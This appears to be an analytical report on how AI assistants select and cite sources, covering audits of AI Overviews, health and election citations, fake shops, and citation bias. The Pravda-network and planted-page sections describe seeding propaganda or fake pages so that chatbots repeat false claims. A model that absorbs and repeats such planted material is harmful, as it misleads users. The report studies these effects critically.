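Suppose two assistants each cite partisan websites in 40% of their answers. The first assistant's search engine returns such sites for 50% of questions, and the model cites them in 80% of those cases. The second assistant's search engine returns them for 80% of questions, and the model cites them in 50% of those cases. The first assistant mainly needs a more careful model and the second needs a better search engine, but an audit that records only the cited links would score them the same.

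The model also determines how a source is described. If an answer identifies a cited page as a campaign website, the reader can take that into account. Citing a weak page is a bigger mistake when search also found a good one than when it found nothing better.

### Google's AI Overviews

Some auditors compare an assistant's citations with ordinary search results for the same question. The largest such comparison in this report covers AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them, and the median overview had eight links.

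| | AI Overviews | First page of results |
|---|---|---|
| Links to social media and other user-generated content | 14% | 50% |
| Links to the five most common sites | 20% | 47% |
| Average credibility score (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Overviews most often cited YouTube (5.5% of links), Wikipedia (4.4%), Facebook (3.7%), Instagram (3.7%) and *USA Today* (2.8%). About half the searches were about sports, so the mix would probably differ for other questions.

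The credibility score combines several sets of ratings of news sites and covers only 60% of the overview links and 49% of the first-page links. The overviews' advantage also depends on which search results are included in the comparison. On average, the top result alone scored higher than the overviews' sources (0.78 against 0.74), and the top five results scored about the same as those sources.

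Much of the advantage seems to come from citing less social media. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison three times, each time using only links that a different set of ratings also covered. With two of the three sets, the gap on the original score shrank from 0.11 to less than 0.01, probably because those sets leave out most social platforms. Among the remaining sites, overviews chose sources about as credible as the search engine's.

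An earlier study by Aral, Li and Zuo found that overviews cited less credible sources than ordinary search did. Xu and colleagues, who found the opposite, suggest that the earlier study's rating categories were too coarse. But that study used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, and when Xu and colleagues tried the same organization's ratings, overviews still cited more credible sources than ordinary search. The choice of questions or the date of the test may better explain the difference.

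About 30% of the sites that overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results. Xu and colleagues infer that Google selects sources for overviews differently from how it ranks ordinary results. A simpler possibility is that the missing sites ranked high in other searches. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Google says that it can run several related searches for an overview and combine the results. The first page of the user's results is therefore only a rough guide to what the model was given.

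Xu and colleagues also tested support. Software split the overviews into 98,020 claims, and an LLM judge compared each claim with all the pages that the overview cited. The pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims, or one in nine:

- 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages.
- 2.7% contradicted a cited page. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
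- 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed.

The true rate may be lower, because the researchers did not download social media pages and some weather pages had changed before they downloaded them. If the missing social media pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. But the test was also lenient, because a claim could pass if any of the overview's sources supported it.

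The rate also depends on whether claims or whole overviews are counted. 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim. This difference in counting may be why other studies report much higher rates. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), for example, mentions a study commissioned by *The New York Times* that put the rate of unsupported answers at 37% to 56%, depending on the model.

Like the earlier citation checks, these figures measure support, not authority.

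### Health questions

In *Authority Signals in Claude AI Health Citations*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) put 3,172 consumer health questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026. They removed answers with no citations and questions that were not about health, which left 10,038 citations.

| Type of organization | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 36.5% |
| Government | 31.6% |
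| Professional associations and advocacy groups | 28.4% |
| Commercial health sites | 2.2% |
| Encyclopedias and reference works | 0.7% |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 0.4% |
| News media | 0.2% |

The Mayo Clinic alone received about a quarter of the citations, and the ten most cited organizations received 58%.

The researchers then coded 542 of the cited pages for ten "authority signals", grouped under four questions:

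- *Who wrote it?* Whether the page names an author and gives credentials.
- *Who published it?* The type of organization.
- *How was it vetted?* Whether the page lists references, has a statement of medical review and is recent.
- *How does AI find it?* The page's length, its schema markup (code that describes a page to software), and three scores from the search-marketing company Moz: page authority, domain authority and spam.

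Claude did the first round of coding, and three people checked it. Statements of medical review appeared on 86% of the commercial pages, 45% of pages from medical institutions and 14% of government pages. Jacques and colleagues suggest that Claude cites institutions on their names alone, while the commercial sites it cites tend to display every sign of quality. They acknowledge that the data cannot show whether those signs led to the citations. That would require comparing these pages with commercial pages that Claude did not cite, which may have medical review statements just as often.

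The role of web search is also unclear. Jacques and colleagues had already studied ChatGPT's health citations with the same scheme. Both assistants favored institutions, but only ChatGPT cited the websites of individual practices. The researchers suggest this may be because Claude searches with Brave and ChatGPT with Bing. But the paper does not state whether web search was on when Claude answered. If it was off, the links came from the model's memory, not from Brave. About a third of the sampled links (296 of 838) were broken, which is consistent with Claude producing them from memory, though links also break when websites move their pages.

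Google's overviews did well on health by similar measures. In Xu and colleagues' data, 11% of the overviews' health links went to user-generated content, compared with 27% of first-page links, and the cited pages supported 95% of the claims, a higher share than on any other subject. These figures come from only 74 overviews.

The low share of journals in Claude's citations is not necessarily a fault. A Mayo Clinic page is a reasonable source for what a symptom usually means, and most people would find it easier to read than a journal article. A systematic review would be a better source for how much a drug reduces the risk of stroke. Jacques and colleagues did not record the claims that the citations were meant to support, so their table cannot be used to tell these cases apart.

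### Partisan sites styled as local news

NewsGuard's audit checked whether chatbots cite "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that look like independent local newspapers. Its analysts published the results in *Politico* on September 25, 2026, as *"Pink Slime" Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*. They based the test on six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers to election questions from seven chatbots.

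*Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that 81 of 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one partisan news site. In 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source the text named. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

ChatGPT cited these sites in 71% of its answers, Copilot and Perplexity each in 54%, Claude in 50%, Gemini in 42%, Meta AI in 38% and Grok in 29%. With only 24 answers per chatbot, most of these differences could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, ChatGPT's rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 85%, and Grok's from about 15% to 49%. NewsGuard built the test around known sites, so the overall rate does not estimate how often voters with ordinary questions would see these sites cited.

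Left-leaning sites appeared in 36% of answers and right-leaning ones in 12%. NewsGuard pointed out that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. The gap may therefore reflect the material available to search engines rather than a political preference in the models.

The assistants are easier to blame for the lack of warnings, though it is harder to warn readers about a site that hides its owners. One of the sites, the *Alaska Independent*, belongs to American Independent Media, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind the similar *Alaska Navigator*. A reader couldn't tell this from either site's name. But a local paper, the *Juneau Independent*, had reported both connections on August 7, seven weeks before NewsGuard published its audit. A search agent that looked up the publisher might have found that report.

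NewsGuard has a financial interest in this problem because it sells ratings of news sources. In May 2026 it announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would show those ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Only subscribers see them. OpenAI and Google did not build the ratings into their products, so the audit does not test whether they work. Like NewsGuard's other ratings, they apply to a whole site, regardless of which claim it is cited for.

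A month later, NPR reported on a similar network in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026). ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers about competitive House races, roughly half of those tested, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and said he had the "Most detailed published affordability plan". It cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

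The *Beacon* has no authority for the claim that McCann's plan is more detailed than the other candidates' plans, because it covers only McCann. A campaign's own material is a good source for what its candidate proposes, so the *Beacon* might have been acceptable for a summary of McCann's plan if ChatGPT had described the site accurately.

Huo reports that Google's products did not promote these sites. Google's search engine may have ranked the sites too low to reach Gemini, so this result does not show that Gemini judges sources better than ChatGPT's model does.

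### State media in chatbots and search engines

An NPR experiment with NewsGuard comes closer to separating the effect of search from that of the model, because it put the same questions to six chatbots and four search engines. In July 2026, NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true (for example, asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled).

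The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely the same rates as the search results did, so the chatbots apparently found similar sources. Yet the chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. They were also less likely than the search engines to leave it completely unchallenged, which for a search engine meant that every relevant result on the first page repeated the story. The summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the chatbots. Google's corrected most of the stories, while Bing's left most of them uncorrected.

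Some answers assessed whether the source had authority for the specific claim. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out unprompted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited petition data.

Meta AI did worse on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The real source was a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't warn until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

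NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to correct a story. The sites may have caused these failures, or both problems may be more common where good sources are scarce. Morgan Wack, a political scientist NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools make more errors when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. This is often true of local elections, which may help explain why the *Beacon* did so well.

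### Audits that include sourcing in a broader score

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study of news answers in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution. Gemini had such problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. These categories mostly concern whether an answer credits the right source and represents it fairly, not whether that source has authority for the claim.

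A test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism in March 2025 was narrower still. Researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. The test measured existence and attribution, because the right source was always the article the excerpt came from.

Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, included source selection in its study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. That figure combines three different faults, so it does not show how often the sources were poor. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, written by one of Forum AI's experts, reports that citing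 a foreign state-controlled outlet counted as a flaw. This is usually a fair criticism, but such an outlet can be the best source for what its government has announced.

According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI also reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. One possible reason is that such answers make more specific claims and so have more chances to be wrong.

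### Choosing the right source in advance

Before its test, States United chose the state's official election website as the right authority to send voters to, because American states run their own elections and the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it. The group then measured how often ChatGPT and Google's AI referred voters to that website.

The audit's main round, in January and February 2026, collected 402 answers to common questions about voting in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. The researchers found no factual errors, but ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39% of its answers, and Google's AI mentioned it in 56% of its written summaries.

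ChatGPT mentioned the official site in 88% of its answers about the nearest polling place but in only 34% of its other answers. States United's explanation is that an assistant doesn't know the voter's address, so it can't name the polling place itself and has to send the voter to the state's lookup tool.

Questions about candidates had the worst sourcing. ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor linked to Wikipedia an average of 5.6 times, and 89% of those answers left out at least one declared candidate. Almost no answers about candidates, from either company, linked directly to the state's election site. This problem isn't visible in the totals for all questions, where state and local government sites received 42% of the study's 3,481 links and Wikipedia received 12%.

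The referral measure has two weaknesses. Around February 2, Google began replacing many of its election summaries with plain lists of links. States United scored these lists at 0%, although they contained an average of at least 1.6 links to state government sites. The score therefore mainly measures whether the text recommends the official site. Also, one question was which states would be swing states in 2026, which a state election office cannot settle, so even a perfect assistant might score below 100%.

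### Why counting websites is not enough

Counting domains is popular because software can sort thousands of links in minutes. It can reveal broad problems, such as heavy reliance on a single publisher. But like *DREAM*'s website ratings, it doesn't take the claim into account, so the transport agency's press release would count as a government source even when cited for what the brake rule requires.

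Rating a whole site can also understate the authority of a source on it. States United puts YouTube in its "mixed and unreliable" category, but state election officials post videos there through verified accounts. A politician's Facebook post may be the best evidence of what the politician promised, even though Facebook scores only 0.41 on the credibility scale that Xu and colleagues used.

A better audit would start from the claim. The table shows what it might record for an invented answer about who is running for governor of Arizona.

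| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | "Five people are running for governor" |
| Suitable sources, chosen before the test | The state's official candidate filings |
| Pages that search offered | Wikipedia, two newspapers and the official filings |
| Page that the answer cited | Wikipedia |
| Status | Two more candidates filed after the last edit |
| Description | The answer does not mention that the list may be out of date |

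This record attributes the error to the model, because the search results included the official filings and the model didn't use them. If the filings had been missing from the results, part of the error would come from the search engine. For an answer with several citations, the record would also need to show whether they trace back to the same origin, as they often did in the answers from Tencent's assistant.

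Outside auditors may not be able to see which pages the search returned. Companies could share those logs, or auditors could give several models the same search results, so that any difference in what they cite comes from the models. Song and colleagues' experiments with swapped source names come close to the second approach, but they did not test whether each source had authority for a claim.

An audit should also repeat each question, because a single answer is weak evidence of which sources an assistant usually cites. When Xu and colleagues repeated a search on different days and got an overview both times, the two overviews cited exactly the same pages in only 0.24% of cases. Their average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages that both overviews cite divided by the number that either cites, was 0.157. At that rate, two answers with eight links each would share only about two.

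The hardest part is deciding which sources are suitable. At least two experts should do this separately, before they see any answers, and should accept more than one source where the claim allows it. This is too slow for 10,000 citations, but an audit can use a much smaller sample. With 300 randomly chosen answers and one claim from each, the margin of error would be at most about six percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap as large as the one between ChatGPT's referrals on polling places and on other questions.

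## Studies of readers and of the web that models draw on

An audit records which sources an assistant cites but not what happens afterward. A reader may open a poor source and reject it, or may copy the answer onto a new web page that another assistant later cites. Researchers have measured some of these steps, but others are so far only plausible.

### Whether citations raise trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own and rate their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got links from a Google search on the answer, while others got random links from searches on other participants' questions.

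Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Citations raised trust, but the difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. If readers in general respond little to additional citations, false corroboration may mislead them less than it misleads models, which respond strongly to repetition.

The abstract states that even random citations raised trust, but the figures support this only weakly. Compared with no citations, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random ones scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, so their gain was only about 0.13. Given the reported standard errors, a gain that small could be due to chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

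It is also unclear why random citations scored lower than relevant ones. Participants could see where a citation led only by moving the mouse over its number, and they did so for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Checking alone could explain the gap only if each check lowered trust by almost three points, but the random citations that people checked still averaged 7.55. Chance differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The clearest finding is that citations raised people's trust even when they had not looked at them.

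People who checked citations trusted the answers less, though this may be because skeptical readers check more often. Finding a random link did not clearly lower anyone's trust in the chatbot's later answers.

### How often people open the sources

Outside experiments, people seem to check even less. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. They clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

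The 1% may be slightly too low, because Pew collected no more than three links from each summary and reran the searches in April, by which time some summaries may have changed. The gap between 8% and 15% does not prove that summaries discourage clicking, because Google shows them more often for long searches and questions, and people may click less after those searches anyway. Many searches also need no checking, and the data do not show how often people open the sources for a medical or legal answer.

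### Unsuitable sources and invented ones

Readers can usually detect an invented citation by looking it up, and software can do this automatically. A real but unsuitable source passes the same check. To notice the problem, a reader has to know that a better kind of source exists, and the page may not mention it. For example, the transport agency's press release describes the brake rule clearly but gives no sign that the regulation has an exception.

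Some unsuitable sources are easy to recognize. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper on AI errors, describes a Google AI Overview from February 2025 that cited an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. Most people who opened that page would probably have understood the joke, but they had to open it first:

share of bad citations caught = share opened × share of those that the reader recognizes as bad

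Suppose readers open 5% of citations, and recognize 90% of the invented ones they open but only 30% of the unsuitable ones. They would catch 4.5% of all invented citations and 1.5% of all unsuitable ones, so ordinary readers would miss most of both kinds. The difference between the two kinds matters more to editors, opposing lawyers and anyone else who checks every citation.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether readers notice unsuitable sources less often than invented ones. Ding and colleagues did not include invented citations. Their random links usually had nothing to do with the answer, which makes them easier to spot than a press release cited as the source for what a law says. A direct test would give readers the same answer with a suitable source, an unsuitable source that states the claim, or an invented one. It would record who opened the source, who objected and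 who relied on the answer anyway.

### Fake shops and planted pages

Unsuitable sources are easier to identify when the question is about where to shop, because a brand is the natural authority on which website is its own. A shop's claim to be the official store proves very little.

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that sells protection against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about online stores for 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it.

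Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers, of which about 9% included a risky site and roughly 5% recommended one. Risky sites were most common, at 16%, in answers to questions about regional stores and international shipping, and assistants sometimes made up a regional store for a brand that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones.

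These rates do not estimate the danger to an ordinary shopper. Podqi wrote the questions, has a commercial interest in the problem and did not measure how many people bought anything. Its definition of a risky site includes abandoned web addresses, which may be harmless until a scammer takes them over. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, so a single figure may soon be out of date.

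TechSpot reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found a similar problem in ChatGPT's shopping results, which included links to copies of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. Neither test shows that the scammers were trying to influence chatbots, since a fake shop built to fool people using a search engine could also reach a chatbot through search.

In other tests, people planted false information. Futurism reports that a BBC journalist wrote a blog post describing himself as a champion hot dog eater, and that ChatGPT repeated the claim to other users. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl in which models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs.

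Assistants had little else to find on either subject, so these tests do not show that assistants will repeat a planted page's claims when good sources contradict them. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* comes closer to testing that, because its invented brand had an official FAQ page as well as false stories elsewhere. Perplexity and Grok repeated the false stories, while ChatGPT cited the FAQ in most of its answers, so at least some assistants can pick the right source when one is available.

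### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Researchers agree that its pages sometimes reach chatbots but disagree about why.

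One explanation is deliberate seeding. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports. The group called this tactic "LLM grooming". A month later, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. At least one developer has acted on the warning by removing the Pravda sites from its model's training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes.

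In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) propose data voids as a different explanation. A *data void* is a topic with few reliable pages, so a search returns whatever else there is. In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

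All 34 answers that cited Pravda responded to narrow questions. Fourteen came from prompts that NewsGuard had used and 20 from prompts about details found only in Pravda stories. None came from the three prompts about false claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links across all kinds of questions.

They also criticize NewsGuard's method. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. These choices could explain much of the difference between a third and 5%, but so could the differences in chatbots and test dates.

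But the narrow pattern does not rule out deliberate seeding. A propagandist trying to influence chatbots would do best on subjects that nobody else covers, so both explanations predict Pravda links on obscure questions. Lawfare argues that disinformation can exploit data voids, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial.

Counting links also cannot show what a model learned in training. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim, but Copilot gave nearly all of the answers that linked to Pravda. Gemini may have taken the claims from other websites or from its training data, and the study cannot establish which. The 416 answers also came from only 13 questions, so the sample is effectively smaller than that total suggests.

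Two experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could give a model the same search results with and without the Pravda network's pages, then add a reliable page on the subject. To test the effect of training, they could train two small models on the same text, but include the network's articles for only one of them. Together, the experiments would show how the network's pages affect answers, though not what its owners intended.

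The choice of remedy depends partly on the result. Blocking the network's sites removes known propaganda but does nothing about the next unknown site, while a good page on a neglected subject could help against both. Some evidence supports the second approach. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which leading models checked facts poorly even with web search but did better with evidence that people had selected. NPR reports that Morgan Wack and other researchers have also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

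### Do models favor famous papers?

A preference for famous sources would protect a model from most fake shops and obscure propaganda sites, but it could also make the model overlook good work that few people know. The best evidence comes from science, where citation counts measure how well known a paper is.

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, compared references suggested by models with those that human authors had chosen. The models broadly followed human habits but favored highly cited papers more strongly. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the real papers cited by ten models had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with field medians of 50 to 100. That comparison overstates the bias, because human authors also cite well-known papers more than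 typical ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared models with human authors more directly. They removed sentences with citations from 1,746 recent papers on language technology and asked six models to fill each gap with real papers and a new sentence. Depending on the model and the purpose of the citation, the papers the models chose had up to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. The difference was largest for papers cited in support of a point. It was much smaller for papers cited as a contrast, where some models chose less-cited papers than the human authors had.

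For contrasts, the larger difference was in age, as the models chose papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those the authors chose. Contrasting sentences also made up only 11% to 17% of the models' citations, compared with 19% of the authors'. Giving GPT-5.1 web search barely changed its more favorable tone. A reader could therefore see the famous paper that made a claim but not the recent one that disputes it.

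Liu and colleagues could analyze only references they found in a database. They matched 87% of the authors' references but only 40% to 82% of the models'. Models are more likely to give a famous paper's details correctly, so dropping the unmatched references probably made the papers the models cited look more famous than they were.

The models had one advantage over human authors, who gave 7% to 10% of their citations to themselves or close collaborators. Less than 2% of the models' citations went to these people. This might help a little-known researcher outside an author's circle, unless the model cites someone famous instead.

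Models favor some papers over others even when the papers' fame is hidden. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the real titles and abstracts of 120 papers on one machine-learning method, with false author names and dates and no citation counts. Each prompt showed 30 randomly chosen papers and let the model cite at most ten. The 12 most cited papers received 23% to 30% of the models' citations, compared with 16% if the choices had been random. Models from different companies preferred much the same papers, so even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the concentration above the random level.

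Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their choices looked almost random. But one person completed 41 of the experts' 53 prompts, and random choices are not necessarily better. Alemohammad and colleagues accept that the models may have recognized famous papers by their titles, or may have agreed about which abstracts were most useful.

Visible popularity can add to this concentration. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) had 1,000 agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol choose which of 114 economics papers to read in full. Half of the agents could see how often earlier agents had chosen each paper. They chose an average of 14.3 papers each and covered 73 papers in total, while the other agents chose an average of 17.3 and covered 90.

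In a second experiment, some randomly chosen papers started with five selections. Later agents chose these papers 60% of the time and the other papers 14% of the time. The head start had nothing to do with quality, so this is strong evidence that popularity alone can make a model more likely to choose a paper. However, the agents only made reading lists, and they may have chosen differently when deciding what to cite.

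These studies measure a preference for famous or popular papers. The harm to sound but little-known work has been argued but not demonstrated. None of the studies shows that the neglected papers were better sources for a particular claim, or that their authors lost readers because of AI.

### When official sources are wrong

A model that always followed official sources would avoid many bad pages but repeat official mistakes. Suppose a transport agency leaves one region out of its accident figures and announces a large fall. A newspaper obtains the missing records and reports that accidents barely changed. A model that always ranks government above the press would repeat the agency's figure, even though the newspaper has better evidence.

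Nobody appears to have measured how often assistants repeat official errors of this kind. The closest evidence is a test by Shah and colleagues. Judges that could spot outdated internet standards from the texts often accepted them when an incomplete record listed them as in force. The researchers created the gaps in the record themselves, so the test shows how deference can spread an error but does not measure how common such errors are.

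Governments can also influence a model by controlling what others publish. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked in English. The same pattern appeared for other countries with little media freedom. This is a reason not to count agreement between official and government-controlled outlets as independent support, although the more favorable answers are not always false.

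### How a weak claim could gain support

Suppose a blogger misreads the preprint on the brake rule and writes that accidents fell by 40%. An assistant repeats the figure and cites the blog. Two companies paste the answer into their own websites without the link. A search agent later finds three pages that agree and presents them as three sources. If the blogger then corrects the mistake, the copies remain wrong and have no link to the correction.

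Each step is plausible, but the evidence for them comes from separate studies.

| Step | Closest evidence | Measured or argued |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant repeats a weak page | Podqi's shopping test and the planted pages | Measured |
| Someone publishes text that a model wrote | Model instructions left in the text of influence sites | Measured for one campaign |
| Models cite documents that models wrote | Alemohammad and colleagues' repeated citation test | Measured in a simulation |
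| Copies make a claim more convincing to a model | Schuster and colleagues' experiments | Measured with invented facts |
| One claim passes through every step on the live web | None found | Argued |

The evidence for the second step comes from *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), a study of an AI-driven influence campaign. The study found traces of instructions to a language model, such as an article that opened by adopting the role of an expert, on 50 of the campaign's 84 websites. A model searched for the traces, so some may be false alarms. But the method misses any site whose owner deleted them, so the real number could be higher.

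For the third step, Alemohammad and colleagues repeated their citation test for 12 rounds with eight of the models. After each round, the 120 papers that a model had just written joined the collection. The original papers' share of citations fell from 100% to 15.6%.

Most of this fall comes from the growing number of AI-written papers, not from a preference for them. By the last round, the 120 originals made up only 8.3% of the 1,440 papers, but they received nearly twice as many citations as that share would predict, so the models still favored them. The test also chose at random which papers each model saw, whereas a search engine might favor either kind. It did not follow individual claims, so it cannot show whether an error gained support over the rounds.

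A rough calculation shows what researchers would need to measure. Let *R* be the average number of new pages that each page with the false figure produces through AI answers. If *R* stays below 1, a single page eventually leads to this many pages in total, including itself:

total pages = 1 / (1 − *R*)

With an *R* of 0.5 the total is two pages, and with 0.8 it is five. The copying would die out in both cases, but five pages are enough to look like broad agreement. If *R* is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies and the copies can keep multiplying. No published study appears to estimate *R*. Researchers could start with a distinctive error, such as a misprinted figure, and use dated copies of web pages to trace where it spread. They would also need to distinguish copies that came from AI answers from those that people made themselves.
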